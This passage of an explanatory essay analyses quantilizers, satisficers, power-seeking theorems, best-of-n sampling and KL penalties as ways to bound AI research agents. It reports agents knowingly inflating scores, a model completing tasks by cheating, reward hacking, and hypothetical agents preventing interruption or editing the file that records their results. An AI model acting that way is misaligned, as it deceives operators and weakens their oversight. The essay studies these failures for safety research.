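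The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$, where $B$ is usually the larger set that an agent can reach by keeping its options open. Write $p(B \mid \theta)$ for the chance that an agent with goal $\theta$ brings about something in $B$. The decision rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, for every goal that makes the agent favour $A$, there are $n$ ways of swapping values between outcomes that make it favour $B$. The swapped goals must all be ones the agent could have, and different swaps or different starting goals must never produce the same one. Then, among all the reorderings of any goal, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$:

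$$\#\{\theta : p(B \mid \theta) > p(A \mid \theta)\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta : p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta)\}.$$

Turner and Tadepalli show that any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable in this way when $B$ contains enough copies of $A$. These rules include the satisficer in the table and a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. A rule that always goes left is not retargetable, because changing the goal does not change its choice.

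A quantilizer over human practice is a less clear case, because its choices also depend on how often people choose each option. Suppose that at the end of a project 98% of researchers hand back the laboratory, 1% keep it to run more tests, and 1% keep it to start something new. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer picks each way of keeping it at most 10% of the time, so it hands the laboratory back at least 80% of the time whatever its goal. With q = 0.01, it always picks the outcome it ranks highest, and in four of the six possible rankings that means keeping the laboratory. The quantilizer is limited here because humans rarely seek power, and a small enough q removes that limit.

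The theorem may not apply to an aspiration-based agent either. If a fixed penalty on gaining control guides its choice among plans, changing its target need not change how much power it seeks. But a target can leave few safe plans to choose from. If reaching 8 with 99% certainty is possible only when nobody can interrupt the experiment, every plan that meets the target involves preventing interruptions.

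Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to make agents more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player moves through a temple. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the reward could not send it elsewhere. A method that explores the whole temple can learn to go wherever the rewards are, and far more combinations of rooms and items lie outside the first room than inside it.

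The main reply is that counting goals does not show which ones training produces, because the theorem weights every reordering equally and training favours some over others. In the laboratory example, two thirds of the orders favour keeping control. If 95% of training runs produced one of the two orders that put handing back control first, only 5% of the resulting maximizers would keep control, and the theorem would still be true. A similar count would suggest that neural networks can't generalize, since almost all the functions that fit a set of training examples give wrong answers on new ones. Networks often give right answers anyway, because training favours some functions over others.

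Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge part of this. In a footnote, they say that reward changes a network during training without ensuring that the network will pursue reward, and they label the step from rewards to an agent's internal goals as speculation. Turner later published a post called *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). Forethought also says that there are reasons to doubt counting arguments, and that its own proposal is less vulnerable to them. Developers can pay a sufficiently risk-averse AI to cooperate whether it wants paperclips or staples, so training can succeed with a much wider range of goals.

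The reply weakens the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that a non-maximizing agent is safe. Operators want a research agent they can use on many different problems, each of which gives it a new goal. People choose those problems, so the goals are far from a random sample of all possible goals, and most of the problems end with the agent handing over a result. But to solve them the agent may need more computing time, wider access or freedom from interruption, and a rule against maximizing doesn't forbid it from acquiring these.

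## What happens over many decisions and many rounds of training?

A quantilizer is limited to 1/q times the harm that human researchers do, but that limit applies to one choice at a time. A research project involves many choices, and developers may train the next agent on the last one's work, so a quantilizer can follow its rule and still do far more harm than the limit suggests. MIRI acknowledged the problem with repeated choices when it announced Taylor's paper, saying that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

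### Why separate choices multiply the risk

Taylor's example is a pair of games. In each, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. Human players choose evenly across the range. An agent with q = 0.125 can quantilize these games in two ways.

It can treat the two games as a single decision, rank all possible pairs of numbers by their total, and draw from the top eighth, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, such as 0.6 and 0.95. Or it can quantilize each game separately and draw both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. Human players choose such a pair only 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 of the time.

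Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. An agent that quantilizes the pair causes harm one time in eight, which is eight times as often as people do. An agent that quantilizes each game separately causes harm every time, which is 64 times as often as people do.

The second agent also scores higher, averaging a total of 1.875 compared with about 1.67, so it is optimizing harder even though both agents have the same q. For $n$ separate choices, the limit on harm rises from $1/q$ to $(1/q)^n$, which is ten billion for ten choices at q = 0.1. To keep the limit at 10 across ten choices, the agent would need a q of about 0.79 for each. For a hundred choices it would need 0.977, so at each step it would drop only the worst 2.3% of what people do.

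### When harm adds up across a project

The limit stays at 1/q if each task does its own harm and the total is the sum. With q = 0.1, the theorem limits the harm from each task to ten times the human figure, so it limits the sum to ten times the human sum. Ten electrolyte tasks do an average of 14.9 in harm when people carry them out and 149 when the quantilizer does.

Taylor warned that assuming this can be dangerous. In her example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. A particular sequence of trades would start a dangerous AI. An agent that quantilizes each trade separately wouldn't produce that sequence, since it ranks trades by profit. But a rule that only adds up harm trade by trade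 would allow it, because no trade in the sequence is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution.

Suppose a data analysis involves ten decisions, such as whether to exclude an outlier, and each has two defensible options that researchers choose equally often. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes whichever option makes the result look stronger. Half of researchers would make the same choice at each decision, but researchers who decided without looking at the result would make all ten of those choices in only one of 1,024 analyses. The quantilizer makes them every time. If the effects of the decisions are additive, it has found the most flattering of the 1,024 possible analyses, which is the one a maximizer would have chosen.

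Early choices can also change which later choices are available. Suppose a tenth of researchers ask for control of the laboratory's robots, and a tenth of those leave the robots running unattended overnight, which causes a harm of 100. The average harm per researcher is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1. If both choices raise the score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes both every time, so its average harm is 100. Only the second choice causes harm directly, but the agent is a hundred times as likely as a person to make both.

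In an intermediate case, the options at each step don't depend on earlier choices, and each possible harm depends on at most $k$ choices. The limit is then $(1/q)^k$, however long the project lasts. For example, a fire that requires a badly stored solvent, a disabled alarm and an empty laboratory depends on three choices, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could make it up to a thousand times as likely.

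A research programme involves both kinds of harm. Spills, wasted materials and injuries in separate experiments more or less add up, so the 1/q limit is a reasonable guide for them. A false conclusion usually comes from a combination of choices, and an agent might also pursue a forbidden line of inquiry through a series of ordinary experiments. Because each experiment is meant to build on the last, operators can't assume that the worst results will come from any one step.

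### Quantilizing a whole project

The direct remedy is to treat the whole project as a single choice among policies, each of which specifies what to do at every stage for every possible result. If the agent picks at random from the top tenth of the policies that human researchers would follow, its expected harm is at most ten times theirs, including harm that comes from combinations of actions.

This protection greatly lowers the score. The table shows ten electrolyte tasks, where scores are added together and people choose their plan for each task independently.

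| How the agent chooses | Average score per task | Average harm over ten tasks, if harms add up | Limit on how much harm from combinations can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | 4.95 | 14.9 | 1 times |
| Quantilizes each task at q = 0.79 | 5.46 | 18.8 | 10 times |
| Quantilizes the whole project at q = 0.1 | about 6.2 | about 40 | 10 times |
| Quantilizes each task at q = 0.1 | 8.51 | 149 | 10 billion times |

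With a limit of 10 on harm from combinations, quantilizing the whole project scores more than quantilizing each task. But its advantage over people shrinks as projects get longer, because good and bad choices average out. For a hundred tasks, the top tenth of human projects would score only about 5.3 per task. The advantage probably shrinks less than this in practice, because some researchers are consistently better than others, so the best tenth of real projects may be much better than average.

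The agent also needs a base distribution over whole projects. In Carey's tests, the options were whole runs of a game, and two people recorded the 3,835 runs for the simulated robot in about four hours. If a research project takes one person six months, 3,835 projects would take about 1,900 person-years.

Choosing at random among whole policies also gives little protection if they all get their reward from the same false reading. Everitt and colleagues' version for policies avoids this problem, but its guarantee becomes weak when an agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding situations, much as researchers spend a lot of their time between results.

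### Limiting how often the agent reaches each situation

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, found a way to plan over many steps without ranking every policy. Her method limits how often the agent reaches each situation, relative to how often a person in its place would. In the robot example, people leave the robots running overnight in 1% of projects. If the agent can reach any situation at most ten times as often as people do, it leaves them running overnight in at most 10% of projects, so its average harm is at most 10 instead of 100.

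Write $\sigma$ for the human policy and $\pi$ for the agent's. Let $Z_\sigma(s)$ and $Z_\pi(s)$ be the shares of time that each spends in situation $s$, with earlier steps counting for more if the operators discount the future. Operators don't set q here. They supply $\eta$, an upper limit on the average hidden harm of the human policy. The agent then chooses the policy that maximizes

$$E_{Z_\pi}[R] - \eta \, \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

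where $R$ is the proxy reward. The second term is the most harm the policy could do, which happens if all the human policy's harm comes from the situation whose frequency the agent increases most. If $\eta$ is large, the agent stays close to human practice.

An ordinary maximizer never needs to randomize, but this agent sometimes does. It also can't simply draw from the top tenth of situations, because it has to reach a situation first. Even so, computing its policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows that an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

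The method assumes a finite list of situations, known probabilities for moving between them, and a harm that depends only on the current situation. To cover harm from combinations of actions, the description of each situation has to include what the agent did earlier. With five options at each step, there are about 9.8 million possible histories after ten steps and 95 trillion after twenty, so even an algorithm that is fast for a given list of situations becomes of little use. Operators could shorten the list by recording only the parts of the history that matter, such as who controls the robots, but they would have to know what those parts are.

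### What happens when an agent does a hundred tasks

Even if tasks are completely unrelated, doing more of them makes a rare event more likely to happen at least once. At q = 0.1, a quantilizer chooses plan E, the forbidden line of inquiry, 1% of the time. Over 100 independent tasks, its chance of choosing E at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

For people, who choose E once in a thousand tasks, the chance is 9.5%. The agent's expected number of E choices is 1, exactly ten times the human figure of 0.1, so the guarantee still holds. But operators may care most about whether E ever happens, particularly if its harm is irreversible.

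Agents could carry out far more tasks than the people they replace. Maier's agents wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 had chosen one of the five plans for each study, it would have chosen plan E about nine times on average, and its chance of never choosing E would have been about one in 12,000.

Suppose a laboratory used to run 20 projects a year and now has agents run 2,000. Pure imitation would raise the expected annual harm from 29.8 to 2,980, although each project is as safe as before. Quantilizing at q = 0.1 would raise it to 29,800. To limit harm per year, operators have to account for both the number of projects and the factor of 1/q. This example does not show how often real researchers do anything like E.

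These figures assume that each agent makes its own random draw. If 100 copies shared one draw, there would be a 99% chance that none of them chose E and a 1% chance that all of them did. The average number choosing E would be the same. Sharing a draw would be safer if the harm could happen only once, as with the release of a dangerous method, but much worse if a laboratory could recover from one accident and not from a hundred.

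Drawing several plans for the same task also weakens the protection. If an agent draws ten plans at q = 0.1 and keeps the highest-scoring one, its chance of choosing E rises from 1% to 9.6%. An operator could cause this unintentionally by asking for ten proposals and approving the one with the best forecast.

### How retraining turns a quantilizer into a maximizer

The base distribution may also change. Suppose developers train a model on a quantilizer's choices and use that model as the base distribution for the next quantilizer. Each round multiplies the probability of each plan near the top of the ranking by $1/q$. If the ranking stays the same, $k$ rounds at $q$ have the same effect as one round at $q^k$.

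| Round at q = 0.1 | Chance of C | Chance of D | Chance of E | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 14.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 109 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1000 |

By the third round, the agent always chooses E, the highest-scoring plan. It still draws from the top tenth of its base distribution, and it has not rewritten its code or built a maximizer. Each version does less than ten times the harm of the one before, so operators who compared each version only with the last would find that they all met their guarantees. A larger q only delays this. The agent always chooses E from the tenth round at q = 0.5, and from the 66th at q = 0.9.

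Some methods for training language models have a similar structure. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate their own best-of-$N$ outputs, so that a model could give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise have picked from several. They use a small $N$, such as two, and repeat the process with a moving anchor, meaning that each round improves on the already improved model. They note that best-of-$N$ sampling repeated $M$ times is equivalent to choosing the best of $N^M$ outputs from the original model. Ten rounds of best-of-two therefore amount to choosing the best of 1,024.

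For the five electrolyte plans, one round of best-of-two gives plan E a 0.2% chance of being chosen. Ten rounds raise that chance to 64%, with an average harm of about 645. This assumes that the model learns each round's choices perfectly, which real models do not.

Sessa and colleagues tested the method on summarizing text and on Google's Gemma models, where it outperformed other training algorithms on several benchmarks. They warn that using too many samples will eventually over-optimize the reward, but using a small number over many rounds of training has the same effect. They also conjecture that their method is more robust to reward hacking than standard training, because it uses only the ranking of outputs and pushes harder to avoid bad ones than to find the best. This may help when a flawed reward gives a few outputs far too high a score, but it wouldn't help with plan E, which ranks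 first whether it scores 10 or a million.

The anchor can also move gradually. *Faster WIND* (2024), which proposes a faster version of this kind of training, describes an anchor that is an exponential moving average of the model's versions, with older versions counting for less and less. This slows the drift, but the anchor still follows the model away from where it started.

People can create the same loop without planning to. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, users pick their favourite to enlarge, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged ones. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when developers train each new model on such choices. In their model of the process, a user sees $K$ outputs and is more likely to pick one with a higher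 reward. No output can become more than $K$ times as likely in one round, so $K$ plays the same role as 1/q.

If developers repeatedly train a model only on the outputs users choose, the average reward provably approaches the highest that the first model could reach, and the variation in reward disappears, even though users sometimes pick a worse output. When users choose among very many outputs, $t$ rounds have the same effect as ordinary training on human preferences with the penalty for leaving the original model reduced to $1/t$, so the effective penalty shrinks with each round. Small experiments on artificial data and CIFAR10, a standard set of tiny images, showed that repeated training amplified biases in how the outputs were chosen.

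### What would stop the drift

The simplest protection is to keep the base distribution fixed. If every new agent quantilizes over the original record of human practice, the average harm stays at 14.9 however many agents the developers train. The record will go out of date, though, and an agent that imitates ten-year-old practice may not know how to use new equipment.

Adding human data in every round is more flexible. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if each round includes some real data along with the chosen outputs, the model stays within a bounded KL divergence of the best fit to the real data, while its average reward still rises above the starting level. But a bounded divergence can still allow a great deal of harm. Suppose a fraction $m$ of each new base distribution comes from people and the rest from the previous quantilizer. If $p$ is E's share of human practice and $e_k$ its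 share of the base distribution in round $k$, then until E fills the whole top fraction,

$$e_{k+1} = m\,p + (1-m)\,\frac{e_k}{q}.$$

E's share keeps growing unless $(1-m)/q$ is below 1, so the human part, $m$, has to be larger than $1 - q$. At $q = 0.1$, the human part has to be more than 90%.

| Round at q = 0.1 | Harm with no new human data | Harm with half human data | Harm with 95% human data | Harm with a fixed base |
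|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 109 | 64.5 | 21.6 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 1000 | 287 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 1000 | 1000 | 26.6 | 14.9 |
| Long run | 1000 | 1000 | 28.3 | 14.9 |

Using half human data in training delays the outcome by one round. The human data keeps routine replication and standard screening in the base distribution, but a quantilizer doesn't select those plans. With 95% human data, the harm settles at a little under twice its original level.

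If the threshold stays fixed, a satisficer that follows human proportions does not drift when developers train the next agent on its choices. All of those choices already pass the threshold, so the next agent makes them in the same proportions. With a threshold of 8, the average harm stays at 7.45 in every round. This is an advantage over a quantilizer, which keeps a fixed fraction of the choices and so selects again every round. The satisficer loses this advantage if developers raise the threshold whenever the agent improves.

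Operators who want to update a quantilizer's base distribution can limit the total selection across rounds. To keep the combined selection over three rounds within a factor of 10, they would need q to be about 0.46 in each round. This requires a record of how much selection went into every earlier model, including models that other companies built.

Human data may also contain the work of earlier agents. Ferbach and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web, already includes generated ones. The research literature could also come to mix human and agent work, and anyone who used it to estimate human practice would then count agents' studies too unless their authors labeled them. Scientists may also copy a plan because an agent did well with it, and labels on agents' studies would not identify those copies.

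## Do today's language models behave like bounded agents?

Best-of-n sampling is the closest thing to a quantilizer in common use. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers also use KL penalties, which reduce a model's reward during training as its behaviour moves away from an earlier version's. Both methods keep a model near a starting point, as a quantilizer does, but a KL penalty does much less to limit rare acts.

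### How close best-of-n sampling comes to quantilizing

An answer can win best-of-n only if it is among the n candidates that the base model writes, so best-of-n makes it at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit. The table compares the two methods on the five electrolyte plans, assuming that the base model chooses plans in the same proportions as human researchers.

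| n | Score of best-of-n | Harm of best-of-n | Score of quantilizer, q = 1/n | Harm of quantilizer, q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.07 | 2.95 | 6.90 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 8.19 | 13.9 | 8.51 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 9.09 | 104 | 9.10 | 109 |
| 1,000 | 9.63 | 636 | 10 | 1000 |

Best-of-10 scores lower than the quantilizer because about 11% of the time none of its ten candidates is better than standard screening. It does slightly less harm, but a quantilizer with q = 0.107 would do the same harm and score 8.47.

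The bigger difference is how people choose q and n. A quantilizer's operators set q to limit harm, while research on best-of-n mostly treats n as an amount of computing to use. When computing gets cheaper, people have a reason to raise n, which loosens the limit on harm.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) presents a method that draws N answers, ranks them and returns one at random from the top 1/M. No answer becomes more than about M times as likely as under the base model, however large N is. An agent that drew 1,000 electrolyte plans and picked one at random from the best 100 would have an average harm of 14.9, compared with 636 if it took the best of the 1,000.

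This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although Sriraman and Block don't cite Taylor's work. They started from the different problem of maximizing reward minus a penalty on any probability above M times the base model's, and proved that the solution is to draw from the top 1/M of the base model's outputs. They still expect most people to use ordinary best-of-n, since M needs tuning just as n does.

Both methods set their limit relative to what the model would propose, not what human researchers would propose. If the model proposed the forbidden line of inquiry (plan E) once in 100 tries instead of once in 1,000, best-of-10 would choose it 9.6% of the time.

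### More samples can make the answer worse

As n grows, the winning answer's score keeps rising, but its real quality often rises and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an early example from 2023, in which a quarter of the human preference labels were noisy and performance fell once n passed 16. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same rise and fall on GSM8k, a set of school math problems. Its remedy is pessimism, which means the agent assumes the worst about answers it can't judge reliably. With pessimism, accuracy kept improving as n grew.

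Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest-scoring answer is often one the reward model has overrated, just as the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as n increases, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their name for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is too strong, because the true reward can rise throughout.

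The electrolyte plans show two of these patterns at once. If one unit of harm again cancels one unit of score, the average true value falls from the start, from 3.46 for human practice to 3.12 for best-of-2 and −5.7 for best-of-10. But the agent's win rate, which is how often its plan is better than a human researcher's, counting ties as half, rises from 50% at n = 1 to 64% at n = 4, then drops to 54% at n = 10 and 3% at n = 100.

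Sriraman and Block's main result, that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal, depends on measuring performance by win rate, which counts losing by 990 points the same as losing by one. They argue that win rate is more natural than average reward because people train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers and never observe a true numerical reward. That seems reasonable for chat answers, where bad replies are about equally bad, but win rate is a poor measure for research with rare, severe harms. Best-of-10 wins most of its comparisons with human researchers while doing nine times as much harm as they do.

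Their proofs also show how quickly a small error in the reward model can grow. If the model misjudges 1% of comparisons between typical answers, it could misjudge up to 10% of comparisons between the answer chosen by best-of-10 and a typical answer. With best-of-100, the upper bound is 100%.

Khalaf and colleagues tested over-optimization on small models. In one experiment, they used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. A larger reward model supplied the "true" reward, and they trained small reward models on its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. When over-optimization appeared, they could avoid it by choosing a suitable n, the number of answers sampled. In another experiment, they made the proxy reward wrong only for the few percent of answers it scored highest. When the errors were in the top 5%, a softer rule that favours high-scoring answers without always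 taking the highest earned 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

Their method for choosing n needs a sample of answers with known true rewards. For a research agent, a sample of 100 human plans would probably not include plan E. Operators who tuned n on the other four plans would settle on n = 4 and expect an average true value of about 5.3. With E's harm included, the average would be 1.4, less than half the human average.

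### Why a KL penalty is a weaker limit

Because KL divergence is an average, a rare act can become much more common at very little cost. Suppose an agent raises the probability of some act from one in a million to one in a hundred. The divergence is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats},$$

and the act is now 10,000 times as frequent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can diverge by up to 2.3 nats from its base distribution, but it would do this act at most once in 100,000 times. An agent with a KL budget of 2.3 nats could do it about 20% of the time.

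The difference also appears in the five plans. An agent that maximizes its score minus a KL penalty multiplies each plan's human share by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the products to add up to 1. With $\beta$ at two thirds, this agent and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 are both about 1.75 nats from human practice, and their scores are similar, at 8.56 and 8.51. But the penalized agent picks plan E 5% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer, and its average harm is about 55, compared with 14.9.

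The limit fails altogether when the proxy score has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely high scores are rare but not vanishingly so. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that an agent can then reach any average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence. For example, suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred would add about 20 to the agent's average score and require a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 would also add about 20, but require only 0.00015 nats.

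If these extreme scores are errors, the operators gain nothing from them. The same problem can affect a satisficer that picks at random among plans above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the base model, because nearly every plan that passes does so because of error. The result also covers a quantilizer with a very small q, since this is equivalent to setting a very high threshold. The quantilizer's harm limit still holds, but the small q makes it looser without benefiting the operators.

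If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty increases true value, without limit if true value is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether this case applied. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama model looked close to a bell curve, which suggests light tails. They also searched for nonsense text that one reward model would overrate. Using the best example 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

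Those were small models by 2026 standards. Light tails alone also don't prevent over-optimization, because the errors can depend on an answer's quality. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only middling answers have any error. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors. They suspect that some such dependence explains why earlier researchers saw over-optimization even with reward models that looked light-tailed.

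### Staying close to a model of people

Both methods have a further weakness when the base model imitates human behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people it imitates. If no human researcher would ever choose some plan, a careful imitator might still give it a probability of one in a million, because it can't rule the plan out from its data. A second agent can then make the plan more common with only a small increase in its KL divergence from the imitator, even though its divergence from the humans would be infinite.

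More data may not solve this. The theorem's idealized imitator weighs every computable explanation of human behaviour and favours those with short descriptions. For any explanation of what people do, another agrees with it until some unprecedented event, such as the opening of a new kind of laboratory, and then predicts behaviour that maximizes reward. Both fit the data equally well, since the event has not occurred. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator assigns it about a millionth of the first's probability. An agent that wants to maximize can follow the second explanation after the event for a one-time penalty of at most about 14 nats.

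Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent mostly learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget to establish the silence, and staying silent after that used little more.

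With a budget of 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction but less successfully. That budget allows behaviour that the base model would produce in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of transcript comparisons. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, so a small divergence per word offers little reassurance if the total is large.

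The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour and scored well, but the agent did not find a general plan for maximizing reward, and these models were too weak to find one.

Cohen and colleagues describe quantilizing as closely related to KL penalties. It has the same weakness, because its limit is also relative to the imitator. However, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose a plan that the imitator picks one time in a million at most once in 100,000 times, as long as it quantilized the whole conversation or project at once. KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats are closer to q = 1/22,000 and q = 1/485,000,000. If operators kept q moderate, the imitator's mistakes would weaken the protection much less.

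Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the human demonstrators assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If one of the models is correct, the imitator is never more likely than the humans to take a given action, so a quantilizer could safely use it as its base. In theory, requests for help become rare as the imitator learns. The ideal version is impossible to compute, and when Cohen and colleagues wrote, nobody knew how to approximate it well.

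### Do models respect a target they have already met?

The methods above limit a model from outside. Developers could also tell a model to hold some quantity at a target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per task. At each step, the model saw the full history of its actions and rewards and replied with one or two numbers.

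| Task | What the model had to do | What usually went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest a resource that regrows faster when more of it is left | Claude harvested too much; GPT harvested too little and fell into a repeating cycle |
| One steady quantity | Keep a level near its target despite random changes | Very little |
| Two steady quantities | Keep two independent levels near their targets | One level rose far above its target |
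| Two growing totals | Divide up to ten units a step evenly between two goals | One goal got everything |

Both models could therefore hold one quantity steady. Failures occurred with two quantities or goals, often after a period of success. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within 10 of their targets for about 40 steps. It then began adding to the second level at almost every step, and that level finished 227 above its target. In another run, it raised the amount it added by five units at a time until it was adding 325 in a single step, and the level ended almost 11,000 above a target of 100.

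The models weren't maximizing their rewards, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare their behavior to a runaway optimizer's. They earned one point for each unit consumed, but once the level was more than 10 from the target, they lost ten points for each unit of distance. In the step where GPT-4o mini added 325 units, it earned 325 points and lost about 110,000 for the overshoot. A competent reward maximizer would have stayed near the target. Similarly, in one run of the fourth task, Claude gave all ten units to the first goal from step 11 onward. By the end, this earned less than one point a step and incurred 460 in penalties for imbalance.

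They suggest that the models may have copied the pattern of their own recent actions. A model that has just written 15, 20 and 25 may write 30 next because that continues the sequence. Another possible explanation is that training has given models a general habit of pushing numbers up. They don't claim to know which is right. Shortening the history might stop the copying, but probably not the general habit. Neither explanation resembles Armstrong's argument, in which an agent becomes a maximizer because doing so meets its threshold.

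The evidence is limited. Both models date from 2024, Pihlakas and Kuriakose did most of the work around a hackathon in early 2025, and they did not test reasoning models. They identified failures by reading the logs and published no overall failure rates, so readers can't tell how common the slides were. The instructions also told the models to optimise for the best rewards, which does not encourage restraint. An explicit hint to balance the two totals improved performance in the fourth task but did not eliminate the failures.

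The results still matter for research agents, because a useful bounded goal usually involves several quantities. Operators who want an electrolyte with a cycle score of 8 also want a low fire risk and a reasonable cost. An agent that can hold one number steady may neglect the others over a long project.

### Stopping when the task is done

Ordinary use of language models is more reassuring. In a 2026 forum debate, people observed that deployed models usually stop when a task is done. Someone who asks a model to fix a bug, for example, normally gets a fix and a short report. If current models were capped maximizers, we would expect much more unnecessary checking than we see.

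But stopping is weak evidence that a model has a safe threshold. Most training examples end soon after the answer, so a model may stop because it has learned that pattern. It may also stop because it has run out of time or money, or because it misclassifies an unfinished task as finished. Many of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested stopped when they had something that looked like a finished paper, which is a bounded goal, but not the one their operators intended.

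Models may also behave differently when they are given a target score. The agents in Epoch's test knowingly inflated their scores when they could not reach the target through real progress, but they might have stopped once they reached it.

Cheating shows the same thing on a larger scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was much higher if tasks completed by cheating counted as successes rather than failures.

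Most of these tasks have a definite end, so an agent that cheats may still be fully bounded. It meets the written condition and stops. Even an agent that isn't maximizing anything may exploit a flaw in the test, because that can be the quickest way to pass. Similarly, a research agent with a threshold of 8 might edit the file that records the cycle count, since that takes less work than developing a better electrolyte.

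### Why a bounded written goal need not produce a bounded learned one

Developers don't write a goal directly into a neural network. They write an objective, such as a reward for reaching a threshold, and training adjusts the network until it does well on that objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise the common assumption that the finished model actually satisfies the objective. They use a standard result that divides the shortfall into three parts. Let $L(f)$ be the loss of a model $f$ on the situations it will really meet, where lower is better. Then

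$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) = \text{optimization error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error},$$

where $\hat f$ is the trained model and $f^*$ is the best possible one.

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every function. Estimation error arises because training uses a limited set of examples, and optimization error arises because training stops before finding the best network of that size. In practice, all three errors are above zero, so Maier and colleagues conclude that a trained model almost surely doesn't satisfy its objective exactly.

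Estimation error matters most here because it changes what the model learns to do. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to associate insects with foliage because most photographs of insects include leaves. It does well on similar photographs but fails when an insect appears against another background, since the training examples did not require it to tell the insect from the leaves.

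Bounded goals have the same problem. Suppose operators train a research agent on a thousand battery problems, with a reward of 1 for any plan that scores at least 8 and 0 otherwise. In every problem, the best available plan is a careful new design that scores 8. An agent that has learned "reach 8" and one that has learned "score as high as possible" both choose that plan every time and earn full reward. If a later problem also offers plan E, the first agent can still accept the careful design, but the second chooses plan E and enters the forbidden line of inquiry because it scores 10.

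Adding problems with higher-scoring plans wouldn't help, because a reward for scoring at least 8 is the same for 8 and 10, so the maximizing agent still gets full marks. This is the training version of Armstrong's observation that whatever satisfies a maximizer also satisfies a satisficer. Operators could distinguish the two agents only by penalizing overshooting, for example with an upper limit or a penalty for using time and equipment. These remedies have the same weaknesses as when operators write them into the agent's rule, and the agent also has to learn them correctly.

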